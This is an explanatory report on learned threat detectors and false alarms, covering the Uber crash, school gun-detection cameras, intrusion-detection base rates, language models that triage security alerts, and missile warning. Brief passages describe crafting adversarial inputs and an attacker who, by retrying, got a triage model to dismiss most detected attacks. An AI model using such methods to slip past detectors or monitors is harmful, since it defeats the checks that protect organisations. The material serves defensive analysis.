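The classifier was probably learned, but engineers had decided to discard the history and delay the braking. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off to avoid radar interference, might have prevented the crash. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

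Uber had changed most of this by the time it resumed road tests in December 2018. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked immediately even if braking could only make a collision less severe. Volvo's system stayed on, and a second person rode in the car. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

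### Distribution shift and calibration

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Zhu, Rea and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks*, found that data from safe experiments were specific to each tokamak, while data from disruptions partly carried over to others. If threat detectors behave the same way, moving one to a new site would mainly increase false alarms, because the harmless background would be different. A crisis could also increase false alarms by changing the harmless background at the original site.

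A model can also rely on a pattern that happens to accompany the threat. In several JET experiments, Ferreira's network gave a disruption probability close to 1 almost from the start, long before anything went wrong. He suspected that it had learned radiation patterns that were common in such experiments but unrelated to the cause of the disruption. A model that relies on such patterns can fail when the experiments change.

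Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the events it scores at 0.9 are real threats. A change in the base rate alone can spoil this, but it is easy to correct:

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of a threat in use / odds of a threat in training)

Bürli and colleagues balanced their training data so that disruptive and stable moments were equally common, although the full data had only about 17 disruptive moments for every 100 stable ones. Even if their network was perfectly calibrated on the balanced data, a score of 0.9 would mean a probability of disruption of about 60% in the full data. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the same score would mean a probability of less than 0.1%. This adjustment for the base rate works only if threats and non-threats still look as they did in training.

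Checking the same event repeatedly can also create a mismatch between the alarm threshold and the share of alarms that are correct. With Ferreira's threshold of 0.85, only 53% to 61% of the experiments with an alarm ended in a disruption, depending on how many of the misses were late alarms. This is probably because the network produced new scores throughout an experiment, and a brief high score could be enough to trigger an alarm.

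### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give the wrong answer. Small changes can have a large effect because a network adds up so many inputs. Suppose z is just a weighted sum of 11,200 inputs, the number in Ferreira's network, and the weights have an average size of 0.1. Changing each input by 0.01, in whichever direction increases z, raises z by 11.2, which is enough to take the score from 1% to 99.9%. An attacker who wanted to hide a threat would make the opposite changes.

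Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave like one when the changes to their inputs are small. The attacker still has to know or guess the model's weights and control its inputs, which is much harder with radar echoes than with a computer file. Miss rates from fusion experiments don't account for this danger, because no attacker is altering the plasma to avoid detection.

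### Compared with hand-written rules

Hand-written rules can be just as wrong about unfamiliar inputs, as the Patriot's criteria were about the descending Tornado, but they don't usually give the crew a probability of 99%. A learned detector's confidence figure can be highest when it is least justified. If an input is far from all the training examples but on the threat side of the boundary between the two classes, z can be very large and the score close to 1. This happens because the score measures how far the input is from the boundary, not whether the training data included anything similar.

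Every copy of a trained model has the same weights, so it makes the same mistakes. The rest of Uber's Volvo test fleet was using the same software as the car in Tempe. If two command posts run the same model on the same data, their agreement doesn't confirm an alarm. Hand-written software has this weakness too, but when the Patriot's clock drifted, engineers could find and correct the faulty calculation. The error in a learned rule may be spread over millions of weights, so engineers usually have to retrain the model, which can also change its other answers.

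Operators also can't inspect a learned detector's reasons in the time available. In 2003, the officers of Alpha Battery checked a supposed missile's flight data. They could still have done so if a network had classified the track, but they couldn't have learned from its weights why its classification differed from theirs. Even without a deadline, Ferreira could only offer a hypothesis about his network's early warnings. Bürli and colleagues made their network reduce the state of the plasma to two numbers, which operators could follow as a point on a map. They think the network would probably perform better without this restriction.

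### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

One remedy is to let a detector abstain when an input is too unfamiliar. To recognise such inputs, designers can measure how far each input is from the training examples, compare the outputs of several separately trained models, or have the model estimate its own uncertainty. *Enhancing Disruption Prediction through Bayesian Neural Network in KSTAR* (2023) takes the last approach and reports an uncertainty with each prediction.

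Someone still has to decide what happens after a detector abstains. Uber's system in effect abstained when it classified the woman as "other", and then treated her as a stationary object. When it detected the emergency, it left the decision for one second to the operator, whom it did not alert.

An invented example shows the cost. Suppose that a detector examines a million events, including 100 threats, and catches 75 of them. Its designers then make it abstain on the strangest inputs, which turn out to be 5% of the harmless events and 40% of the threats, because new kinds of attack tend to look strange. If it is as good as before on the remaining events, the results depend on how the system treats the abstentions:

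- If abstentions count as harmless, the detector catches 45 threats instead of 75.
- If abstentions trigger an alert, it catches 85 threats but adds up to 50,000 false alarms.
- If abstentions go to people, they have about 50,000 cases to check, of which 40 are real.

Nobody can check 50,000 cases with only seconds to decide. The designers must therefore accept 30 more misses, accept tens of thousands of false alarms, or let the detector answer even when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

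## Gun-detection cameras in schools

Companies that sell gun-detection software for school cameras have a person check each image the software flags before the police are called. That person often looks for only a few seconds before deciding whether the image shows a gun. Hundreds of American schools use such systems, and two of the main suppliers are Omnilert and ZeroEyes. Omnilert's system failed to raise an alert before a fatal shooting in Nashville in January 2025, and nine months later it mistakenly flagged a student near Baltimore who was holding a crisp packet.

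### From a video frame to a police response

The software runs on a school's existing cameras. It labels the objects in each frame and scores anything that resembles a gun. If the score passes a threshold, a reviewer at the company receives a picture and usually a short video clip, then dismisses the alert or forwards it. ZeroEyes sends confirmed alerts to the police and the school together. In Baltimore County, which uses Omnilert, the school district's safety staff check the alert again before they call the police.

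Nearly all the published times for the early steps come from the companies. Musa, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, quotes Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, as saying the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and an emergency response usually starts within 20 seconds. An Omnilert press release gives a best case of three seconds for the human check and two more to start a response, such as locking doors or calling the police. ZeroEyes (2026) claims its alerts can reach police and school officials three to five seconds after detection.

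| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags a possible gun | Less than 1 second | Company's claim |
| Company's reviewer checks it | 3 seconds at best | Company's claim |
| Response starts | 5 seconds at best, usually under 20 | Company's claim |
| District staff check it | 1 to 2 minutes | One incident in Baltimore County |
| Police arrive after a call | 6 minutes | The same incident |

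Omnilert also advertises that its high frame rate gives the software three to five times as many chances per second to detect a gun as rival products. The benefit is probably smaller, because successive frames are nearly identical. Each frame is also another chance of a false alarm. At 15 frames a second, 7,000 cameras produce about 3 billion frames in an eight-hour day, so one false alarm per 100 million frames would mean about 30 false alarms a day.

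### Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killed a 16-year-old schoolmate in the cafeteria and then himself. He fired 10 shots in 17 seconds, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). Omnilert's gun-detection software was running at the school but did not detect his pistol.

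The day after the shooting, a school district spokesman told reporters that the technology had failed to detect the gun, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). District officials later said that the gunman had been too far from the cameras, while Fraser said that the gun had not been visible to them. In a statement published in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting. Now he's suing the company*, Omnilert said that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. One of these was in the cafeteria but pointed at a different part of the room, and the company understood that the gunman had kept the pistol hidden until he attacked.

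If this is right, no threshold could have prevented the miss, because the software never received a picture of the gun. Omnilert points out that the same cafeteria camera later triggered alerts when police officers drew their guns. So the software was working and could recognise a gun in that room. But officers searching a building probably keep their guns in view much longer than this student did, so detecting their guns is weak evidence of how often the system would catch someone like him.

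Omnilert has a legal interest in blaming camera placement. A student who was shot in the arm sued the company in May 2026, alleging that it had not properly disclosed how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has ruled on this allegation. Unfamiliar angles and lighting can also cause the system to miss a gun in full view, because the images differ from those it was trained on, a problem known as distribution shift.

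Even a well-placed camera would have left very little decision time. If the pistol had come into view at the first shot, a response that began 20 seconds later would have come after the last shot. A response within five seconds might have locked some doors, but the police could not have arrived in time. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa that such systems have "zero chance of actually preventing a school shooting", because attackers usually hide their weapons until just before they use them.

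Gun-detection cameras have more time to spot a gun when an attacker carries it openly through the halls. The Nashville school district says its gun-detection software, Omnilert, would have raised an alert at the Covenant School, a private Nashville school where an intruder killed six people in March 2023, but nobody can test this claim. The district has also put Omnilert on more cameras and installed entrance scanners from another company, Evolv, to find concealed weapons, but these can miss weapons too. In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through Evolv scanners and, according to police, later stabbed a classmate.

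### Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged what he was holding as a possible gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), issued jointly with the county police, gives the official timeline:

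- **7:04 p.m.:** Omnilert issues an alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06:** The district's head of school safety, a school safety manager and a school-safety official from the police department review the alert and cancel it.
- **7:17:** The school's principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after school hours, that officer calls the local precinct.
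- **7:23:** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police pointed their guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. According to The Banner, they found the crisp packet, which he says he had already put in his pocket. He and three friends sued the district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. Simpson (2026) reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* that, according to the complaint, eight officers came and handcuffed all four boys.

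Omnilert blamed the detector's error on the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated the incident, attributed the error to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with an object extending slightly beyond the fingers near his hip. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the lawsuit alleges the software gave a 90% probability of a gun. The company's reviewers checked the alert first and forwarded it, but the district's check stopped the error within two minutes.

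The police came because the principal didn't know about the cancellation. The Banner reports that, according to the Inspector General, the principal received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Someone doing this on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation text. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

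Under the district's rules, principals received alerts only for information, and the safety office decided whether to call the police. It isn't clear how well principals knew this. The district told investigators that it had trained them in person before the system went live, but had no attendance records to prove it.

Allen is Black, and his family suspects racial bias. The Inspector General found none, reasoning that the software looks for objects and doesn't consider race. That rules out race as a deliberate input, but a detector can still make more errors for one group than another, for example if an object contrasts less with darker skin. Testing for this would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

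### Recalling an alert

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. Any of them could act on it, so a cancellation helps only if everyone sees it. If each recipient had a one in 10,000 chance of overlooking a cancellation and calling for an armed response, 1,000 cancelled alerts a year would lead to about 1.5 mistaken calls a year. With five recipients, there would be one every two years.

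A correction is even harder to deliver once somebody has repeated the alert by telephone. The precinct received a report of an armed person from a colleague, and a later update to the Omnilert notification could not change what officers had heard. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the Inspector General's finding that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. According to the lawsuit, the officers who came had not seen the cancellation. During the June 1980 missile-warning alarm, by contrast, the Pentagon's duty officer used a conference call to make sure all the command posts knew there was no attack.

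Baltimore County could have withheld alerts from principals until the safety office had confirmed them. That would have prevented the mistake at Kenwood, but in a real attack it might have left people in the building with up to two minutes less to lock doors. The Inspector General instead recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff view them in Omnilert's app rather than in text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations.

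The Kenwood staff had more time than they seem to have thought. The first officer arrived 19 minutes after the alert, and no one had reported a shot. The police had reason to come, because an armed student could still have been dangerous. But one successful phone call to the safety office would have settled the matter, and the staff had 13 minutes to make it before the principal contacted the school resource officer.

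### A clarinet in Florida

At Kenwood, human review before dispatch worked, but the communication afterwards failed. At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, the review itself failed. On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes' software flagged a student carrying a clarinet, and the company's reviewers, who have military or police experience, passed the alert to the police. The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched the classrooms.

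The picture was unusually misleading. According to a police report obtained by WKMG News 6 (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, 2025), the boy wore camouflage and a tactical vest and held the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle". He had dressed as a film character for a themed day at school.

Police dispatchers then examined the image more closely and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). The officer found the boy in the band room. WKMG News 6 says the dispatchers reviewed the school's security cameras, so they may have seen more than the picture ZeroEyes sent. Either way, a second look helped, which suggests that the first reviewers had too little time or too low a threshold for sending an alert. Unlike at Kenwood, the dispatchers who had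 sent the officer also gave him the correction.

Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, told the Post that neither the company nor the school thought it had made an error. The district's superintendent also said the system had worked as intended. The alert was still a false alarm, because there was no threat, but Alaimo may well be right about the decision. If a picture leaves a substantial chance that someone is aiming a rifle down a school corridor, sending the police can be the better choice even if the object turns out to be a clarinet.

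We can't estimate from one case how often ZeroEyes' reviewers make either kind of mistake. Reviewers who see hardly any real guns may come to demand strong evidence, as people do in experiments with rare targets. Marlow expects the opposite from someone who is told that a computer has found a gun and that seconds may be critical. Alaimo says that school and police officials want the alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt", which supports Marlow's view, at least for ZeroEyes.

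### False alarms in a district with 7,000 cameras

The Inspector General's report contains some of the few figures on alerts that don't come from company publicity. Matthews reports that Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of what the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to Baltimore County between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If both figures are right, fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's flags needed the police. The 96% figure calls for some caution because Newsweek produced Matthews's article with an AI assistant, and The Banner's account of the same report doesn't mention the figure.

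The students allege in their lawsuit that more than 99% of alerts were false. The Inspector General's figures don't quite support this, since some alerts were for replica guns, which the software arguably recognised correctly. But if the alerts that reached the district typically scored 90%, the scores are badly calibrated, because far fewer than 90% of those alerts involved real danger.

Even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alerts in a district like this. Suppose that its 7,000 cameras record 100 million handheld objects in a school year (about 80 per camera per school day), of which five are real guns. The software flags 90% of the guns and one in 4,000 harmless objects. The company's reviewers forward 95% of the flagged guns and 4% of the harmless objects, and the district's staff then call the police for 95% of the remaining guns and 0.5% of the remaining harmless objects.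 Only the 4% is based on a reported figure. The last column gives the positive predictive value at each stage:

| Stage | Harmless objects | Real guns | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| In view of a camera | 100 million | 5 | 0.000005% |
| Flagged by the software | 25,000 | 4.5 | 0.02% |
| Forwarded by the company | 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.4% |
| Reported to the police | 5 | 4.1 | 45% |

The two human checks remove 24,995 false alarms and wrongly dismiss an average of less than one real gun every two years, about as many as the software misses. The result depends heavily on the number of guns. With one real gun a year instead of five, only 14% of the calls to the police would be justified. The calculation also leaves out guns that no camera records, as in the Antioch case.

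We can't calculate a miss rate from alert records, because missed guns often leave no record. ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons, but in a statement to Undark the company described them as "fake and real guns". To turn that number into a detection rate, we would need to know how many real guns its cameras recorded. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who has studied these systems, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in real-world use.

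### The companies' and districts' defence

Omnilert says its system worked as designed at Kenwood because it detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review. Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that Baltimore County's superintendent also defended using the system. In the joint statement of 28 October, a county councilman said that the district and police had shown him cases in which Omnilert "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the statement doesn't describe any of them. Both companies describe their software as one of several layers of protection, which is a reasonable answer to the complaint that it can't find hidden guns.

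Alaimo's case for alerting on slight doubt depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If one officer looks around a school and leaves, the false alarm may do only a thousandth of the harm of a missed gun. The harm can be far greater if several officers arrive with their guns drawn, because they might shoot a frightened student. According to the Kenwood lawsuit, one officer thanked the boys for not running away and said "that would have been a real problem".

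Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network also warned in the Post of "alarm fatigue", another name for the cry-wolf effect. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that students were moved while officers searched the building, and that the officers found no weapon.

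## Learned detection of computer intrusions

Nearly everything that an automated detector examines on a computer network is harmless. Intrusion detectors scan records of logins, program launches and network connections, and raise an alert when these suggest a break-in. Analysts in a security operations centre check the alert and decide whether to act.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two kinds of detector. A signature detector compares activity with patterns that people have written for known attacks. An anomaly detector learns what is normal for each user or machine and flags whatever is unusual. Signatures can identify known attacks quickly but tend to miss new ones, and a signature loose enough to cover variants of an attack also matches more harmless activity. An anomaly detector can catch new attacks, but much unusual activity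 is harmless, and an intruder may be able to teach the detector that his own activity is normal.

### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If we count every ten records as one event, there are 100,000 events a day, and two of them are intrusions. For a detector that catches 70% of intrusions and gives a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, the positive predictive value is

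(0.00002 × 0.7) / (0.00002 × 0.7 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 58%

The table repeats the calculation for higher false-alarm rates:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | The same share if the detector caught every intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 58% | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1.4 | 12% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.4% | 2% |

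The share of alerts that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on whether the detector catches 70% of intrusions or all of them. Axelsson thought that most operators would lose faith in a detector even if half of its alerts were real, the same cry-wolf effect. In published tests, a few detectors came close to his target false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, but the rates of several others were 10 to 1,000 times too high.

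His figures for intrusions were guesses, and he treated each intrusion as a single event. Real intruders often leave traces in several places, so a detector can combine weak signals about the same person or machine before it raises an alert. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this approach on a simulated company network with about 415,000 events a day and 26 types of attack. Signatures alone caught 73% of attacks but produced 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, they caught almost none. The best method for combining signals caught 71% within the same limit.

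Collecting evidence for longer did not always help. When Canale let old signals fade over 24 hours instead of one, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day, presumably because harmless oddities added up too. One of the better methods caught 62% of attacks within the limit, but only 32% on a network ten times as large, because there was ten times as much harmless activity for each attack.

These results come from a simulator in which every system keeps good logs. Canale also tried the methods on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that included a staged attack. The "never seen before" signals fired 32,000 times a day, and the methods found the attackers within the limit only once.

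### Why laboratory accuracy has often failed in use

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why learned detectors did well in research but were rarely used in practice. The reasons they gave included the serious consequences of errors and attackers who adapt. In 2019 Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues used Android malware to show that two testing mistakes can make a detector look better than it is. One is testing it on an unrealistically large share of malware. The other is training it on programs from after the test period, which gives it information about attacks that did not yet exist during that period. In 2022 Daniel Arp and colleagues found that such flaws were widespread in published security research.

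Testing a detector on an unrealistically high proportion of intrusions inflates the share of its alerts that are real. Suppose a detector catches 70% of intrusions and raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless events. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of intrusions and harmless events, 99.9% of its alerts would be real, compared with 1.4% at Axelsson's site, where intrusions are much rarer.

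Canale reports that a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs caught 99.92% of malware with 0.1% false alarms. Canale then retrained it, leaving out all harmless programs built with one common set of programming tools, and tested it on those programs. At its ordinary threshold, it flagged 29.9% of harmless programs instead of 0.09%. At any threshold strict enough to keep false alarms to 1%, it caught no malware. The network had apparently learned to recognise the tools used to build harmless programs, which happened to distinguish them from malware in the training data.

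Distribution shift also made a threshold unreliable over time. Canale trained a different model on three months of data and set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Over the next eleven months, the model's ability to rank malware above harmless programs barely changed, but the false-alarm rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. A team that monitored only the ranking would have missed this increase.

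New attacks lower detection rates more than the passage of time does. After tuning the signature rules, Canale wrote ten types of attack, and the share that the rules caught fell from 85% to 22%. The share caught by the best method of combining signals fell from 97% to 30%. Axelsson had similarly reported that, in a test for DARPA, the US military's research agency, detectors did much worse on attacks unknown to their designers. False alarms did not rise in that test, but he suspected this was only because the harmless traffic had stayed the same.

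### How analysts handle alerts

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven operations centres. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often gave false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title comes from one interviewee and doesn't mean the tools were wrong 99% of the time.

Most of those alerts were what analysts call benign triggers, which correctly report what the rule describes, although the activity is legitimate. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will fire constantly at a company that needs an old version for its business. Analysts reserve "false alarm" for an alert with no security-related event behind it. Both kinds lower the share of alerts that involve an attack. Better-written rules can remove only the false alarms, and someone who knows the company has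 to explain the benign triggers.

Sometimes harmless activity is hard to distinguish from an attack. One centre monitored a company that sold a "drop table", apparently a side table that folds down. The same words are part of a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because a real attack would trigger it too.

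Benign triggers are routine alerts, and analysts often handle them by adding an exception for the machine or program concerned. This saves time, but an intruder who exploits, for example, outdated Java on an exempted machine may then go unnoticed. Unusual alerts take more investigation. Analysts at one centre saw a flood of network messages of a type they did not normally see, and the networking team could not explain it. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling them.

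Analysts often have little time to investigate each alert. Some survey participants worked for large organisations that received more than 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. Twenty analysts dividing 100,000 alerts between them in one eight-hour shift would have about six seconds for each. In practice, software first combines the alerts into fewer alarms, and analysts depend on it to do this well.

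Analysts also have reasons to set their own thresholds high or low. Those who monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass on many doubtful alarms for fear of missing something. At the American retailer Target in 2013, by contrast, a new detector found the malware that was stealing customers' card data, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, but nobody there acted on it.

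*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) suggests that analysts often judge alarms correctly without being able to explain why. Twelve employees of a security operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right in 83% of cases but seldom gave a correct justification. They may have recognised familiar alarms from experience, in which case they might do much worse with a new kind of attack, but a study of 12 people is too small to establish that.

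### From first entry to spread

Decision time on a network depends on how soon an intruder moves from the first machine to others, because removing the intruder then takes much more than disconnecting one computer. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) calls this interval the breakout time and reports that for criminal intrusions in 2025 it averaged 29 minutes and was as short as 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes an intruder who began copying data out within four minutes of entry.

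CrowdStrike describes the average as a 65% increase in speed from 2024. This implies that the average time fell by about 40%, from about 48 minutes. The company sells detection and response services, so it benefits when customers believe that attacks are getting faster. It also knows only about the intrusions it observed, which may not be typical.

If an intruder takes 29 minutes to spread, an alert comes ten minutes after entry, and each check takes six minutes, an analyst can check only three alerts before the intruder spreads. The analyst will find the intrusion in time only if the real alert is among those three.

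Detection can also take far longer than the breakout time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, states that the company, which hosts AI models, had detected an intrusion by autonomous AI agents "earlier this week", largely with its own AI. According to SecurityBrief UK, a language model separated significant signals from routine activity, and correlating those signals revealed the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates the intruders' first action to 9 July and their last to 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. If the detection came on Monday 13 July, the agents had been active for about four days.

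### Language models that sort alerts

A language model that sorts alerts, such as the one at Hugging Face, reads each alert, may search the logs for related activity, and then closes the alert or passes it to an analyst. Closing an alert about a real intrusion is a miss, and usually nobody will look at that alert again.

The results of recent tests vary widely. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave several models 100 alerts, half of them real, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 98% correctly. In a second set of 35 alerts, GPT-5 caught four of the five real attacks. With only five attacks, the true detection rate could be from about 28% to 99%.

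*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity. It tested five common ways of organising the investigation, all with an older model, GPT-4.1, and each closed at least 40% of the alerts that came from attacks. Tsegai and colleagues then designed their own system, AIDA, in which one copy of the model proposes a decision, a second challenges it, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA closed 3.1% of the attack alerts.

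Canale tested two of Google's Gemini models on 114 alerts from the simulated network. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected.

| Test | Share of alerts that were real | Attacks wrongly dismissed | Harmless alerts wrongly passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues, five common methods | 18% | 40–70% of alerts | Up to about 7% |
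| Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA | 18% | 3% of alerts | About 1% |
| Canale, Gemini models | 57% | 31–44% of attacks | 8–10% |

AIDA's result is promising, but the test probably overstates its accuracy. Its designers had studied how the other methods failed on the same alerts before they built it. All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, so the test included little variety. The base rate was also high, with 18% of alerts being real. If it were 1% and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, only about 45% of the alerts it passed on would be real, compared with 95% in the test. That would still be much higher than the 1% in the original queue.

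The common methods failed partly because the model treated an empty search as evidence that there was no attack. With one method, the model closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no related records, and 30.3% when they found at least one. An empty search may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place. Asking the model to review its own decisions added more errors than it removed. With one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and made 79 right ones wrong.

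A model can also learn the wrong threshold. Canale trained a small model with a points system. It earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and nothing for passing one on. Closing an attack cost 1 point, and passing one on earned 0.5. If an alert is real with probability p, the average scores are

closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

passing on: 0.5p

so closing is better whenever p is below 0.4. In effect, the points made a miss only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. After this training, the model closed 43% to 86% of attack alerts of types it had not seen, up from 36% before. Canale suspects that the points system was responsible but could not prove it, and a penalty five times as large for closing an attack had mixed results.

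Attackers can also exploit a model's mistakes. In Canale's simulation, an attacker who saw each verdict and could try again needed at most eight attempts to get the cheaper Gemini model to dismiss 56% of the attacks it had initially caught.

Canale's remedy is to restrict which alerts the model may close. Alerts with a high risk score go straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only if its stated confidence is at least 90%. In three simulated runs, this system reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and the larger Gemini model removed none of the 127 detected attacks from the analysts' queue. In three further runs, it removed four. But the stages before the model missed another 82 attacks in the first three runs, mostly of types that the rules had not been tuned for.

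There is little evidence on how much time the models save. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a language model reduced the simulated time per alert from 7.5 minutes to 6, but the test used only six invented alerts. In Canale's tests, the models took only 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per alert, so most of the saving should come from alerts that analysts never have to open. If a model removes 30 false alarms a day and each would have taken 7.5 minutes, it saves nearly four hours a day, as long as nobody has to check the alerts it closed.

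### Automatic containment

When an intruder can spread in 27 seconds, no analyst will check the alert in time. The alternative is automatic containment, in which software disconnects a machine, locks an account or deletes a file as soon as the alert appears. Target's detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had turned that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, this is common, because most operations centres distrust their tools too much to let them interrupt the business.

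Whether that caution is reasonable depends on what would be shut down. If wrongly disconnecting a laptop does 1/500 as much harm as letting an intruder spread, disconnecting it is worthwhile when the chance of a real intrusion is above 0.2%, so even alerts that are real only 1.4% of the time justify it. If wrongly shutting down a hospital's patient records does half as much harm as an intrusion, shutting them down is worthwhile only when the chance is above one in three.

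This calculation counts each mistake separately, which is unrealistic when there are many. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the system at Axelsson's site would wrongly disconnect workstations about 100 times a day. If the site had 30 workstations, each would lose its connection about three times a day, and the staff would soon turn the system off. An intruder who knew the rule could also trigger it deliberately to stop the company's work.

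*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting makes sense against an intruder who needs half an hour to spread, but it gives up the main advantage of automatic containment against one who needs 27 seconds. A short, reversible restriction may be a better compromise. For instance, software could block a laptop's new connections for ten minutes while an analyst checks the alert. The user would lose ten minutes to a false alert instead of a day, so the threshold for acting could be lower.

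According to Alahmadi and colleagues, one analyst whose company monitors other firms' networks said they could alert customers but had no authority to shut down communications. Another said their team's first duty was to keep systems available, because outages led to fines. Such fines discourage wrongful shutdowns more than they discourage missed intrusions.

There seem to be no published figures on how often automatic containment shuts down healthy systems. Companies could count these errors fairly easily, because users notice at once when they lose access. The benefit of containment is harder to measure, since nobody can observe how far a contained intruder would have gone.

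## Proposals to use learned models in missile warning

Military officials and companies are working on learned models for missile warning, mainly to make sense of more data, reduce false alarms and save time. But nobody can measure how well such a model would recognise a nuclear attack, because no missile-warning crew has ever seen one. Companies that use language models to sort security alerts can measure some of the models' errors, because break-ins are common.

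### Two standards for a warning

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, set out how warning is meant to work in its Strategic Instruction 534-16 of September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a censored copy in 2018. Its director cautions in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) that a newer version may have replaced the instruction and that newer equipment may be in use.

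The instruction sets different standards for strategic and theatre warning. Strategic warning is for national leaders and must be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". The system looks for confirmation from both satellites and radars. Theatre warning is for forces within reach of shorter-range missiles, which leave much less time to respond. Theatre commanders have therefore adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, in which they prioritise the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one and accept more false reports.

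Both standards can be sensible, because a false theatre warning may only send soldiers to a shelter, while a false strategic warning may reach a president who has minutes to decide on nuclear retaliation. But the two systems share satellites and a control station, so one fault can affect both. Hayes also worries that a regional error could now spread within minutes through a more centralised system. He calls it "misleading if not delusional" to base decisions on the idea that information will be unambiguous. According to the instruction itself, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

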